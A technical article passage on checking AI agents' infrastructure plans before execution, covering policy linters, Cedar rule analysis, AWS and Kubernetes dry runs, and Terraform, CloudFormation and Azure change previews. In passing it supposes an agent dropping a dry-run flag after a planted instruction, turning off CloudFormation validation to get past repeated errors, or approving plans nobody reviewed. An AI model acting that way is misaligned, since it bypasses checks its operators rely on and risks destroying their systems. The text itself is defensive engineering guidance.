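Plan-Lint is a much smaller open-source tool for checking agents' plans. It takes a plan as structured data, tests it against Rego rules before anything runs, and returns either a pass or a list of violations. Its package page, under the name plan-linter, also lists checks for loops among the plan's steps and for passwords or personal data being sent to unsafe places. In the sample code, the surrounding program executes the plan only if the result is valid. As with OPA, the check gives no protection if that program ignores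 the result or if the agent can reach the provider by another route.

A model that drafts a rule can misread the requirement and still produce valid code. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns written access rules into Rego, checks the style, compiles the code and runs it on requests it should allow and requests it should refuse. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) defines a correct policy as one that passes the same four checks. But Prose2Policy generates its tests from the same components it extracted to write the rule. If it misreads "approved" as "submitted" during extraction, the rule may pass the tests even though both are wrong. Someone who knows the purpose of the requirement is more likely to notice the mistake.

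### Checking the rules themselves

As rules accumulate, people who add one rarely reread all the others. Offline analysis looks for faults in the rules before checking any plan against them. The tools in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* cover every possible request, rather than the handful that ordinary tests try. They translate the rules into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, the same kind of program that Zodiac uses to build its test cases.

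Let $p(q)$ mean that the "permit" rule $p$ matches the request $q$. The rule is unreachable if no $q$ makes $p(q)$ true. One of AWS's examples permits refunds for customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", which is impossible because each customer has one tier. The author meant "or". A rule is redundant if another rule, $p'$, already permits everything it does, which means that no request satisfies

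$$p(q) \land \lnot p'(q)$$

Conflicts occur between a rule that permits an action and one that forbids it. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under \$100 for Gold customers, and a second forbids refunds under \$500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Each rule makes sense separately, but the prohibition always overrides the permission, so the permission never has any effect.

The same method can compare the rules before and after an edit. If $P(q)$ means that a whole set of rules allows the request, the solver looks for a request that satisfies

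$$P_{\text{new}}(q) \land \lnot P_{\text{old}}(q)$$

Any solution is a case that the edit newly allows. In an AWS example, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An editor then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the original rule excluded, now gets the discount, even though the added condition seems to make the rule stricter.

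This kind of analysis is practical because Cedar has no loops, but the analysis tools can have faults. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) explains that a subtle mistake in translating rules into formulas can silently make the results wrong, and that testing often misses it. Cedar's developers therefore have to write a formal proof of correctness for each new analysis.

Gaps are harder to find than conflicts because somebody has to state what the rules should achieve. For example, a company could check whether the rules would allow any request to delete a production resource without approval. A sound proof shows that the original rule about production deletions would not. The engine would still allow the deletion of the untagged disk, because the formula treats a resource as production only if it is tagged as production, and analyzing the rules cannot establish whether the tag is right.

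### How files written by people score

Evaluating AI-written files requires a human baseline, because human-written files also break many of the scanners' rules. For *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023), Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues ran Checkov on 812 public Terraform projects from GitHub. They collected the projects between September 2022 and April 2023, before agents commonly wrote such files, and removed tutorials, coursework and deliberately insecure examples. The published version, *Assessing the adoption of security policies by developers in terraform* (2025), adds a second scanner, tfsec, whose maker, Aqua Security, has since moved towards Trivy for scanning Terraform files.

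| Cloud | Projects | Checkov checks | Passed | Pass rate per check | Mean pass rate per project, Checkov | Mean pass rate per project, tfsec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 401 | 59,045 | 45,171 | 76.5% | 69.1% | 44.3% |
| Google Cloud | 274 | 23,127 | 14,821 | 64.1% | 55.9% | 59.1% |
| Azure | 137 | 5,385 | 3,159 | 58.7% | 51.9% | 53.2% |

AWS projects have the highest average with Checkov and the lowest with tfsec. The scanners' different sets of rules probably explain much of the difference. Even where both tested the same policy, they disagreed on 326 of 3,026 checks. Verdet and colleagues judged 97 of the disagreements by hand and found Checkov right in about four-fifths of them.

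Pass rates also varied widely between kinds of rule. In the AWS projects, 98.9% of Checkov's checks for excessive administrator rights passed, compared with 25.9% for encryption of stored data and 15.4% for logging and monitoring. A failed check doesn't always mean that the system is unsafe. For example, a user may encrypt data before sending it to the cloud, which the Terraform file won't show.

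These figures are easy to misuse as a yardstick for AI, because a rate per check can't be compared with a rate per file. If a file undergoes $n$ checks and each passes independently with probability $p$, the chance that the whole file passes is

$$p^n$$

If ten checks were independent and each had a pass rate of $p = 0.765$, about 7% of files would pass all ten. Real checks aren't independent, since a careful author tends to pass many of them together, so the true share of clean files could be quite different. But a pass rate of 76.5% per check is compatible with very few files passing every check. If a study found that 30% of AI-written files had no failed checks, that wouldn't show that the AI did worse than the people behind these 401 AWS projects. A fair comparison would run the same version of the same scanner on both sets of files, for similar tasks, and count the results the same way.

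## Request dry runs: asking the provider whether it would accept a call

A provider can refuse a call that is well formed and breaks none of the company's rules, for example because the agent's login lacks a permission. A request dry run can reveal this in advance. The caller sends the real API call with an extra flag that stops the provider from making the change. Some providers check more than others, and the amount of checking sometimes varies between one provider's services.

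### Different tests under one name

EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual machines and their disks. An agent could rehearse the disk deletion in the cost-cutting plan with this command:

```bash
aws ec2 delete-volume --volume-id vol-0f3a9c21d7e45b680 --dry-run
```

According to *dryRun*, AWS's reference entry for the flag, EC2 checks whether the caller has the required permissions. It returns an error either way: `DryRunOperation` if the caller has them and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. In $D(a, s_t, u)$, this check depends mostly on the caller's identity $u$. AWS doesn't document it as testing whether the disk exists or whether a server is using the disk, so an agent shouldn't infer either from a pass.

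Other AWS services use the same name for broader tests. Key Management Service (KMS), which looks after encryption keys, also checks the call's parameters, according to AWS's *Testing your permissions*. Kinesis Data Streams, which carries continuous flows of records between programs, gained the flag on 1 September 2026 for five calls that read or write records. AWS's *Test your permissions and request inputs with dry run* describes the most complete test of the three:

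| Service | Permissions | Parameters | Existence of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC2 | yes | not documented | not documented |
| KMS | yes | yes | not documented |
| Kinesis | yes, except for the stream's encryption key | yes | yes |

Before Kinesis had the flag, customers often tested their permissions by sending a request that was bound to fail later, such as a record above the maximum size. AWS's *Amazon Kinesis Data Streams now supports a dry run feature* (2026) warns that if AWS raised the limit, the test record would end up in the production stream.

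For Outposts, AWS hardware installed on a customer's own premises, the *dryRun* flag instead checks whether a proposed change to server types and sizes fits the available capacity, according to AWS's documentation.

Google's *Change validation*, a general rule for designers of its APIs, requires a request marked `validate_only` to go through the same permission checks and other validation as a live request. Most APIs may choose whether to offer the option, but those that do are supposed to give it this meaning. AWS's flag doesn't have one meaning across services, so an agent whose dry runs pass on three AWS services needs to look up what each one tested.

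### Reading the result

All three AWS services in the table return an error when a dry run passes. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun," the New Feature* (2026) describes a trial of the Kinesis flag two days after its release. AWS's command-line tool exited with code 254 both when the dry run passed and when AWS denied permission, so a script has to check the error's name to tell the two apart. An agent that treats every error as a failure would try to fix a call that had passed.

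Kinesis also limits dry runs to one per second for each stream. When Classmethod sent 60 dry runs, 12 at a time, 32 passed and Kinesis rejected the other 28 for exceeding the limit. Sixty real writes sent the same way all succeeded. The error had a different name from the one in AWS's documentation, and a real write to a busy stream can produce it too. It means the caller should try again later, and does not indicate whether the call is valid.

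The dry runs didn't change the data, and the stream was still empty after 176 of them. But dry runs can still affect other work. AWS charges for KMS dry runs as it does for ordinary requests and counts them against the same quotas, so an agent that made thousands of dry-run decryption requests could use up the quota that the company's own programs need.

### Server-side dry run in Kubernetes

Kubernetes has a much more thorough test, known as server-side dry run. For the first step of the cost-cutting plan, which reduces a service from six copies to two, the command might be:

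```bash
kubectl apply --dry-run=server -o yaml -f shop.yaml
```

The file `shop.yaml` is the manifest with the new number in it. The kubectl tool sends the edit to the API server, the program that receives all requests to the cluster, and marks it as a dry run. The documentation from Kubernetes describes a process that matches a real request in everything except storage:

1. Authentication. The server identifies the caller, or rejects the request with status code 401.
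2. Authorization. The server checks whether this caller may edit this object, and returns 403 if not.
3. Merging and defaults. The server merges the edit into the stored object and fills in missing fields that have a default value.
4. Mutating admission. Programs that the cluster's administrators have installed can alter the object.
5. Validation. The server checks the resulting object against the rules for its type.
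6. Validating admission. Other installed programs can reject the object but can't alter it.
7. Response. The server would now write a real change to the cluster's database. In a dry run, it skips the writing and returns the object that it would have stored.

Many of the installed programs are admission webhooks, which are separate services that the API server calls over the network. A sample response in Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* sets the number of copies to 3. If the company's cluster had a webhook like that and the agent requested two copies, the dry run would return an object with three. The agent therefore has to read the returned object as well as check that the request passed. `kubectl diff` makes this easier by printing the differences between the live object and the result of the dry run.

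Misspelled fields are another reason to read the response. Suppose the edit contains `replica: 2`, without the final "s". With kubectl's default settings, the server rejects the unknown field. If a program sends the same edit straight to the API, the server by default ignores the field and reports success with a warning, and the returned object still has six copies.

kubectl also has a client-side dry run, `--dry-run=client`, which only prints the object that kubectl would send. The server never processes the change, so this skips the server's validation and all admission programs. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* explains that developers added the server-side version because of these omissions. In older instructions, a plain `--dry-run` means the client-side kind. An agent that copies the flag from an old tutorial will get something close to static analysis, even though the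 command looks like a test on the live cluster.

### When the dry run fails and the real request would not

Some webhooks do more than examine an object, and might add every new service to an inventory or open a ticket for the security team. A dry run mustn't set off such side effects, but the API server can't determine what a webhook's code does, so it relies on a declaration by the webhook's owner. Declaring `None` means the webhook never has side effects, and `NoneOnDryRun` means it suppresses them for requests marked as dry runs. If a webhook that applies to the request has neither value, the server doesn't call it and fails the whole dry run.

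In the forum thread *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a user running Elastic's search software on Kubernetes got an error that one of the software's webhooks "does not support dry run". The error arose because the cluster listed the webhook's side effects as "Unknown", so the proposed change itself may have been fine. The cluster ran Kubernetes 1.18, from 2020. Current versions require any new webhook to declare one of the two safe values, so this error should be less common now. But Kubernetes doesn't verify the declarations, and a webhook wrongly marked `None` could still open a ticket during a dry run.

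A few fields in a dry-run response are unreliable because the server generates new values for each request. *KEP-576* (2018), the Kubernetes design proposal for the feature, proposed leaving an object's unique identifier and any randomly generated name empty, along with the version number of a newly created object. According to the current Kubernetes documentation, these values are instead likely to differ in the real request, as are network addresses, ports and anything that a mutating admission program sets. An agent shouldn't copy any of these values into a later step.

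### What the live platform adds

Static analysis accepts a well-formed identifier even if the object doesn't exist. A Kubernetes dry run returns `NotFound` if the call edits a missing object, and `AlreadyExists` if it tries to create an object whose name is taken. Kinesis also reports a missing stream.

Actual limits can also differ from published ones. AWS's reference for Kinesis gives a maximum record size of 10 MiB, but Classmethod's stream had a limit of 1 MiB. A dry run rejected a record one byte over the stream's limit. A static checker using the published limit would have passed it.

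The caller's permissions are particularly hard to work out from a plan. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting API request errors*, a user who launches a virtual machine in a particular subnet needs permission for the machine, its disks, the image it starts from, the subnet, the network interfaces, the key pairs and the firewall groups. The launch call may name only a few of these. Having AWS evaluate the policies attached to the agent's login is easier and safer than reading them all and trying to predict the result.

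A Kubernetes dry run applies the rules installed on the target cluster. These may differ from the company's written policies, for instance if one team installed a webhook without telling the people who maintain the rules for agents. Webhooks also receive the caller's username, so they can accept an edit from an engineer and reject the same edit from an agent.

### Accepted, then overloaded

A Kubernetes dry run ends before the cluster starts working towards the new desired state. According to *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, from Knative, a project that runs web services on Kubernetes, the control software doesn't act, no Pods start, and nothing tests whether the program is ready for traffic. A Pod is the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers, and each copy of the service in the cost-cutting plan is one Pod.

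If the agent had proposed adding copies, the change could still fail after the cluster accepted it. There might be no machine with enough free memory for another Pod, the container image might not exist, or the program might crash when it starts. The cluster could also reject the new Pods under its own security rules. Kubernetes enforces its built-in Pod security checks on Pods but not on the Deployment that creates them, so a Deployment can pass while all of its Pods fail. The checks also have a warning mode that does cover Deployments, which is another reason for an agent to read warnings.

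Deletions can stall too. Kubernetes marks an object for deletion, then removes it once other programs have finished their cleanup. If one of them never finishes, the object stays.

The first step of the plan reduces the number of copies, which needs no extra memory and no new image, so few of these problems apply to it. However, the step can still have no effect. Broadcom's *Inside the Supervisor or Guest Cluster, scaling down the deployment/daemonset doesn't delete the pods* describes clusters that accept a request to scale down and report no failure, but keep the same number of Pods.

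The more serious risk is that the reduction works. Suppose that the service receives $\lambda = 900$ requests per second at its busiest time and that each copy can handle $\mu = 200$. With $n$ copies, the load as a share of capacity is

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda}{n\mu}$$

With six copies, $\rho = 900/1200 = 0.75$, which leaves some spare capacity. With two, $\rho = 900/400 = 2.25$, so requests arrive faster than the service can answer them and the backlog grows by 500 every second. After a minute, 30,000 requests are waiting, and most users have probably seen an error or given up. The service needs at least five copies at peak, so the agent could have removed only one of the six.

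The dry run would return a valid object with two copies even at the busiest hour, because the API server's checks don't use $\lambda$ or $\mu$ unless the company has installed a rule that does. If the agent makes the change at a quiet time, the service may look healthy for hours afterwards.

### Why a sequence of calls is hard to rehearse

A dry run leaves the live state unchanged, so a series of dry runs can give different results from the same series of real calls. Suppose the agent decides to keep a backup of the disk in another region before deleting it. It needs three calls, here with some parameters left out:

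```text
CreateSnapshot(VolumeId = "vol-0f3a9c21d7e45b680")
CopySnapshot(SourceSnapshotId = ???)
DeleteVolume(VolumeId = "vol-0f3a9c21d7e45b680")
```

AWS assigns the snapshot's identifier when it creates the snapshot. A dry run of the first call returns `DryRunOperation` and no identifier, so the agent has no identifier to use in the second call. If the agent invents one, a pass would at most confirm that the agent has permission to copy. The dry run of the deletion doesn't depend on the backup, so it can pass even if the real copy would fail.

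Kubernetes has the same difficulty because it treats each edit as a separate request and can't combine several into one transaction. A manifest might create a namespace (a named partition of the cluster) and then a service inside it. The namespace passes its dry run, but the service fails because the dry run didn't actually create the namespace. A plan that deletes an object and creates a new one with the same name also triggers a false alarm, because the old object still exists when the server tests the creation.

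Dry runs can also produce false passes. If a namespace has 100 GB left in its storage quota and a plan requests two 60 GB disks, each request passes on its own because a dry run doesn't use any of the quota. When the plan runs, the second request fails and the first disk remains.

One way around this is to make each change before rehearsing the next one against the new state. That works well when the early steps are harmless, such as taking a snapshot, but badly otherwise, because a failure at the third step leaves the first two done. The alternatives are to rehearse on a temporary copy of the system, which costs money, or to use a change preview, which covers the whole plan together.

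Time is a problem even for a single call, since a colleague may change the object between the dry run and the real request. Kubernetes lets the caller attach a condition:

```bash
kubectl scale deployment/shop --current-replicas=6 --replicas=2
```

According to Kubernetes' *kubectl scale*, a caller can make the command change the number of replicas only if the current number is the one they expect, such as six. A caller can also include the version number of the object it last read, and the server rejects the update if the object has changed since. These conditions detect edits to the same object, but not a new admission rule or a rise in traffic.

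### The permissions a rehearsal needs

Kubernetes authorizes a dry run exactly as it would the real request. EC2 has to do much the same, because its dry run tests the caller's permissions. A dry run of a disk deletion returns `UnauthorizedOperation` unless the agent is allowed to delete the disk, and an agent with that permission can delete it for real by running the same command without `--dry-run`. The agent might omit the flag by mistake, or because an attacker planted an instruction in something it read.

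This makes it difficult to have an agent that can dry-run every call without being able to change anything. A company could do the dry run under a weaker identity, but the result depends on $u$. A refusal might then reflect only the weaker identity's permissions, without showing whether the identity that would carry out the plan would also be refused.

Some platforms let users test permissions separately from other checks. Microsoft's *Bicep What-If* describes an Azure validation mode that requires only read access to each resource. It can find faults in the configuration, but it doesn't establish whether the eventual caller may deploy it. Kubernetes can check permission alone through a request called a SubjectAccessReview, which names a user and an action and returns whether the user has permission. Because it doesn't process the action, it can't detect that an object is missing or that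 an admission rule would reject the action.

In Kubernetes, a company could also give the agent an identity with permission to edit and then block its real edits at the admission stage. The API server sends a validating webhook the username and whether the request is a dry run, so the webhook could reject every request from the agent's identity that isn't marked as a dry run. The server must be set to reject requests when the webhook is unreachable, which is the default, and the agent must not have permission to change the webhook's configuration.

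A more general solution is a separate service that holds the credentials. The agent sends it a proposed call, and the service adds the dry-run flag, forwards the call and returns only the response. The agent then can't turn a dry run into a real change by leaving out the flag. On Kubernetes, impersonation lets an authorized caller act as another user, so the service could test the call under the identity that will later make the change.

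The service holds credentials that can alter the live system, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. Its code must set the dry-run flag correctly on every call it forwards and refuse any call for which the provider has no dry run. For example, Kinesis has the flag for reading and writing records but not for deleting a stream, so the service could forward a deletion only as a real request.

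## Change previews: predicting what a whole plan would alter or delete

A change preview lists the predicted effects of a whole plan. It handles sequences better than dry runs of individual requests do. In the backup example, the agent couldn't dry-run copying a snapshot because the snapshot had no identifier yet. If a Terraform file declares both the snapshot and the copy, Terraform's preview shows "(known after apply)" in place of the identifier and still predicts the rest of the plan.

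A preview covers only what one tool manages. For the cost-cutting plan, `terraform plan` can preview the database edit, but previewing the new number of copies requires `kubectl diff`. The disk deletion is a direct API call, so only a request dry run is available for it.

### How Terraform computes a preview

By default, `terraform plan` refreshes the recorded state from the provider and then compares it with the configuration, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. If $r$ is the recorded state and $a$ is the configuration, then

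$$\hat{s} = \text{refresh}(r, s_t, u) \qquad\qquad \text{preview} = \text{diff}(a, \hat{s})$$

Here $\hat{s}$ estimates the part of the live state $s_t$ that the caller $u$ can read. The option `-refresh=false` skips the refresh, so $\hat{s} = r$. HashiCorp warns that the preview may then be incomplete or incorrect.

Even a refreshed $\hat{s}$ can be wrong. HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, a design document for plugin developers, describes the refresh as a "best effort". Some properties are write-only, so the plugin can't read their current values. The provider may also have added features that the plugin can't query. When a value comes back different, the plugin has to determine whether the provider reformatted it or somebody changed it outside Terraform, which is usually called drift.

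The plugin then predicts what each resource will look like after the change and marks any value it can't predict as unknown. It also determines whether the provider can update the resource in place or has to replace it.

### The one-line database edit

The third step of the cost-cutting plan changes a database setting that the provider can't alter in place. Storage size can be such a setting. On Azure's managed PostgreSQL servers, customers can increase the storage but not decrease it, according to Microsoft's *Scale storage size*. Suppose that the company's database is one of these servers and the agent halves its storage:

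```hcl
storage_mb = 262144    # previously 524288
```

Static analysis found nothing wrong with this line. If the plugin handles the reduction by replacing the server, the preview looks like this:

```text
-/+ destroy and then create replacement

  # azurerm_postgresql_flexible_server.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "azurerm_postgresql_flexible_server" "orders" {
      ~ id         = "/subscriptions/..." -> (known after apply)
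      ~ storage_mb = 524288 -> 262144 # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Terraform would delete the database and create an empty one with the same settings and less storage. The edited file doesn't contain the old value or the word "delete", so a reviewer who read only the file would have to know how Azure treats this setting to predict the deletion. Other harmless-looking edits also force a new server, such as changing the administrator's login name, according to Pulumi's documentation for these servers.

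Programs can read the preview as JSON. In the example in HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, a replacement has these fields:

```json
"actions": ["delete", "create"],
"action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update"
```

A policy check that looks for "delete" as the only action would miss a replacement, which Terraform lists as both "delete" and "create". The rule should test whether the list contains "delete" anywhere. Terraform's exit code is less informative than this list. `terraform plan -detailed-exitcode` returns 0 for no changes, 1 for an error and 2 for any changes, so adding a tag and deleting a database both return 2.

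### Static analysis or dry run?

`terraform plan` reads the live state, which static analysis can't do. A plugin on the machine running Terraform then predicts the changes, but the command never submits the writes, so the provider has no chance to reject them.

A change preview is better classed as a dry run, because its result depends on $s_t$ and $u$. The same file can produce a different preview after somebody deletes the database, or for a caller who can't read the database. With the refresh turned off, the result depends only on the file and the recorded state, so the preview is closer to a policy check, $C(a, F)$, with the recorded state as the supplied facts.

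Terraform's preview is a weaker dry run than the server-side version in Kubernetes because it doesn't test whether the caller has permission to write, whether the quota has room or whether the provider will accept the new settings. This matters for the database because the preview shows Terraform deleting the old server before it creates the new one. If Azure accepts the deletion and then rejects the creation, the company has no database. Engineers can set an option that makes Terraform create the replacement first, but this doesn't work if the two servers need the same unique name.

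### CloudFormation change sets

AWS CloudFormation manages resources in groups called stacks. To preview an update to a stack, a user submits a new template, and CloudFormation returns a change set listing the resources the update would add, modify or remove. CloudFormation makes none of these changes until someone executes the change set.

For each modified resource, a field called `Replacement` is `True`, `False` or `Conditional`. AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks* (2026) works through an update that changes three properties of one server:

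| Property | Does changing it require a new server? |
|---|---|
| Purpose tag | never |
| Server size | conditionally |
| Login key pair | always |

CloudFormation sets `Replacement` according to the most disruptive change, so the value is `True` for the whole server. Without the new key pair it would be `Conditional`, and the user would have to look up the conditions. According to AWS's *describe-change-set*, the field is also `Conditional` when changing a property always requires replacement but CloudFormation can't yet determine the new value.

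CloudFormation creates the new resource before deleting the old one, the reverse of the order in the Terraform preview. Another field, `PolicyAction`, shows what happens to the old resource. For a database, `ReplaceAndDelete` could mean losing the data. With `ReplaceAndSnapshot`, CloudFormation takes a snapshot, and with `ReplaceAndRetain`, it keeps the old database.

An ordinary change set compares the new template with the previous one and ignores drift. In November 2025, AWS (2025) introduced drift-aware change sets, which also read the live configuration. Suppose that a template gave a program 512 MB of memory, and an engineer raised this to 2,048 MB through the web console during an outage. An agent now submits a template with 1,024 MB:

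| Type of change set | Value before | Value after | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 512 MB | 1,024 MB | doubles the memory |
| Drift-aware | 2,048 MB | 1,024 MB | halves the memory |

The second row is correct. AWS computes both change sets on its own servers, so a provider's preview doesn't necessarily use the live state.

Executing a drift-aware change set also brings every resource in the stack into line with the template, including resources whose entries the user didn't edit. If the agent had left the memory at 512 MB in the template and changed something else, an ordinary change set would have listed no change to the memory, while a drift-aware one would have listed a cut from 2,048 MB to 512 MB and made it when executed. An agent that switches to drift-aware change sets without reading them could therefore undo an emergency repair.

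AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* lists some exceptions. CloudFormation uses the values from the previous deployment for secrets such as passwords and for resource types that it can't compare with the live state. It leaves alone values that AWS adjusts, such as the size of an auto-scaling group. It can also mistake a permission that another stack has attached to a resource for drift, and remove it.

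### Which CloudFormation checks block a plan

CloudFormation's pre-deployment validation started with three checks, on property syntax, name conflicts and non-empty storage buckets. The six current checks differ in whether they block a plan and when they run:

| What CloudFormation checks | If the check fails | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Properties fit AWS's schemas | blocks | change sets, direct creations and direct updates |
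| New names are not already in use | blocks | change sets, direct creations and direct updates |
| A storage bucket due for deletion is empty | warns | change sets only |
| The account's quotas have room | warns | change sets only |
| No existing configuration recorder in the region conflicts with a new one | warns | change sets only |
| A container-image repository due for deletion is empty or allows forced deletion | warns | change sets only |

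An agent that updates a stack directly therefore gets none of the four warnings.

Even with a change set, the warnings are easy to miss. In an example from AWS's *Accelerate infrastructure development with CloudFormation pre-deployment validation and simplified troubleshooting*, a developer corrects a typo in a bucket's name. CloudFormation can't rename the bucket, so it plans to create a new one and delete the old one, which contains files. The operation that creates the change set has the status `SUCCEEDED`, while the failed check appears in a separate list of events, in the mode `WARN`, so an agent has to read both. If the developer executes the change set anyway, the deletion fails because AWS won't delete a bucket with files in it.

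AWS lists the resource types that the validation skips, including DocumentDB databases, ElastiCache clusters, access keys, some permission policies and custom resources, whose behaviour the customer's own code defines. Classmethod's *CloudFormation Now Supports Early Validation That Detects Issues Such as Resource Conflicts* describes a test with names that were already taken. The validation caught the conflict for a storage bucket but not for a user account. The change set for the user account passed, then failed on execution with the error `AlreadyExists`, and CloudFormation rolled the update back.

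Users can also turn validation off for a single operation. AWS suggests doing so when a known false positive blocks a deployment or when a few seconds' delay matters. An agent that keeps getting a validation error might also turn validation off, so a company may want a policy check that rejects operations that do this.

### Azure what-if

Azure's preview is called what-if. It takes a file in Bicep, Microsoft's language for describing Azure resources, or an equivalent JSON template. Azure's deployment service then predicts the changes. The user chooses how thoroughly it validates the file:

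| Level | What Azure validates |
|---|---|
| `Provider` (default) | syntax, resource definitions, dependencies and permission to deploy everything in the file |
| `ProviderNoRbac` | the same, but with only read permission on each resource |
| `Template` | syntax and structure |

The default level checks for permission to deploy, which `terraform plan` doesn't do. The `Template` level does only static validation and skips checks such as whether a resource is available, so passing it is much weaker evidence than passing the default level.

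What-if gives each resource or property one of seven change types:

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Create | The resource is in the file but doesn't exist yet |
| Delete | The resource exists but isn't in the file, and the deployment will remove it |
| Modify | Azure will redeploy the resource and some properties will change |
| NoChange | Azure will redeploy the resource with the same properties |
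| NoEffect | The property is read-only, so Azure will disregard the value in the file |
| Deploy | Azure will redeploy the resource, and its properties may or may not change |
| Ignore | The resource isn't in the file and will stay as it is, or what-if stopped before analysing it |

Azure's preview marks a resource "Delete" only for JSON templates deployed in "complete mode", in which Azure removes whatever the template leaves out. It shows other deletions as modifications to a resource. In Microsoft's example, an edited file omits one of a virtual network's two subnets. The summary line reads "1 to modify", because Azure treats the subnet as a property of the network. A program that searched the preview only for resources of type "Delete" would miss the subnet's removal.

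### False alarms

The same example contains a false alarm. These two lines appear together in the output:

```text
- properties.privateEndpointVNetPolicies: "Disabled"
- tags.Owner:                             "Team A"
```

The minus sign marks a deletion. The tag will be deleted because the new file leaves it out, but the first property will not change. It was never in the file, and Azure, which set it by default, will do so again. Microsoft calls such incorrect predictions "noise" and plans to filter them out as what-if matures.

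Unresolved references cause another kind of false alarm. A Bicep file can set a property through a function that looks up a value from another resource. What-if can't run the function, so it compares the current value, say `true`, with the text of the expression and reports a change every time. Similarly, CloudFormation's drift detection can report drift when the template gives a size as 1024 MB and the live resource gives it as 1 GB.

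An agent can find the noise by previewing the file before editing it. If the company has already deployed that file, the preview should be empty, so anything it lists is either noise or drift. The agent can then compare this list with the preview of the edited file. It shouldn't automatically discard the items common to both, because some may be drift that a deployment would actually overwrite.

Some false alarms are dangerous to act on. HashiCorp describes a case where a plugin lacked the correct credentials or permission to read existing resources. Terraform reported that objects had changed outside its control and proposed to create resources that were already in its records. An agent that approved the plan could have created duplicates. HashiCorp has also deprecated the separate `terraform refresh` command, which updates the recorded state directly, because of the risk from misconfigured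 credentials.

False alarms also make real changes easier to overlook. If a preview lists forty deletions and thirty-eight are false, a reviewer may stop reading before reaching the subnet that the plan would actually delete.

### Omissions, and why "ignored" doesn't mean "unchanged"

A preview can also leave out changes that will happen. Large Azure deployments often consist of templates nested inside other templates. What-if stops expanding these after 500 nested templates, 800 resource groups (Azure's containers for related resources) or five minutes, and labels all the remaining resources "Ignore".

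Suppose a deployment has 520 nested templates and the edited database is in the last one. The preview would label the database "Ignore" even if the deployment were about to change it. A database that isn't in any of the files, and that the deployment won't touch, gets the same label.

What-if leaves other resources out of the list entirely. It occasionally fails to analyse a whole module (a reusable part of the file) and omits everything in it. Recent versions of Azure's tools print a diagnostic message when this happens, but version 2.74.0 of the command-line tool gives no warning. What-if also omits resources from nested templates that the file includes by link. Similarly, a CloudFormation change set leaves out changes inside nested stacks unless the user asks for them.

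Previews have smaller gaps where a value doesn't exist until the change happens. Terraform marks such a value "(known after apply)", which means it could turn out to be anything of the right type, including the current value. In the database preview, the new server's identifier is unknown. If firewall rules or monitoring alerts in the same configuration refer to that identifier, Terraform may have to change or replace them too.

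Several labels are easy to misread as "no change":

| Label or result | Why the resource might still change or differ |
|---|---|
| Azure: Ignore | what-if may have reached a limit before analysing it |
| Azure: Deploy | what-if had too little information to compare properties |
| Terraform: (known after apply) | the value will be settled during the change |
| CloudFormation: `Dynamic` | CloudFormation can't determine the action or value yet |
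| CloudFormation: `UNKNOWN` or `UNSUPPORTED` drift | CloudFormation couldn't compare the resource with its live state |
| CloudFormation: `IN_SYNC` for a stack | the stack may contain nothing that drift detection can check |

A program that reads previews needs to classify each resource as "will change", "won't change" or "undetermined". If it treats "undetermined" as "won't change", a plan can pass because the preview tool failed to analyse it. The program also needs a list of the resources that should be in the preview, so that it can detect missing ones.

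The absence of a warning can mislead in the same way. Terraform used to report every outside change it detected. According to IBM's support documentation, newer versions report outside changes only when they relate to something Terraform proposes to modify, so a system may have drifted even if the preview doesn't mention it. The `-target` option leaves out even more because it restricts the preview to chosen resources and whatever they depend on. HashiCorp advises against using it routinely.

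Bugs in the tools can also produce wrong previews. Spielmann, Zakhour and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Infrastructure-as-Code Engines*, describe the engine as the part that turns a configuration into a graph of resources, compares it with the recorded graph and works out the operations. They cite one bug report in which Terraform found a nonexistent cycle and halted the deployment, and another in which it lost a dependency between two resources, leaving the order of operations undefined. They warn that such faults can omit a resource or remove critical infrastructure while the deployment appears to succeed.

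These faults are hard to test for because there is rarely an independent record of the correct result. EMIaC, a tool by Spielmann and colleagues, generates many sequences of edits that should produce the same graph and runs them on simulated infrastructure. For example, adding a server, then adding and removing a database, should leave the same graph as adding the server alone. If the engine produces two different graphs, at least one is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which.

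The tests exercised 98 statements in Terraform's code and 1,313 in Pulumi's that each tool's official tests had missed. Terraform's developers adopted three of the new tests. These results show gaps in the official tests but don't measure how often previews are wrong. The simulated infrastructure also leaves out the real plugins, which determine whether changing a database requires replacing it, so the tests would miss a plugin's mistake about that.

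### When the system changes after the preview

HashiCorp calls a preview that isn't saved for execution a "speculative plan". If the agent later runs `terraform apply` without a saved plan, Terraform computes a new plan and asks for approval. The new plan may differ from the one a colleague reviewed, so an agent that approves it automatically could make changes nobody has checked.

The alternative is to save the plan to a file and apply that file:

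```bash
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform apply tfplan
```

Terraform then performs only the actions in the file. It doesn't ask for approval again, so any review has to happen between the two commands. Both the file and its JSON version contain passwords and other secrets in readable form, even if Terraform hides them on the screen. A company that gives the JSON to a language model for review would also give it those secrets.

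Terraform refuses to apply a saved plan if the recorded state has changed. A reply to kansberry, in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains the test. Each version of the recorded state has a serial number, which rises when Terraform stores new contents. The saved plan includes the serial number from the time of the preview, and the two must match exactly. Suppose that the agent saves its plan at 10:00, when the serial number is 41, and a colleague changes the database at 10:05:

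| How the colleague makes the change | Serial number at 10:10 | Result of applying the saved plan |
|---|---|---|
| Through Terraform | 42 | "Saved plan is stale" |
| Through the web console | 41 | Terraform goes ahead |

The test compares two records and does not check the live database. It protects against changes that other people make through Terraform using the same recorded state, but not against changes made outside Terraform.

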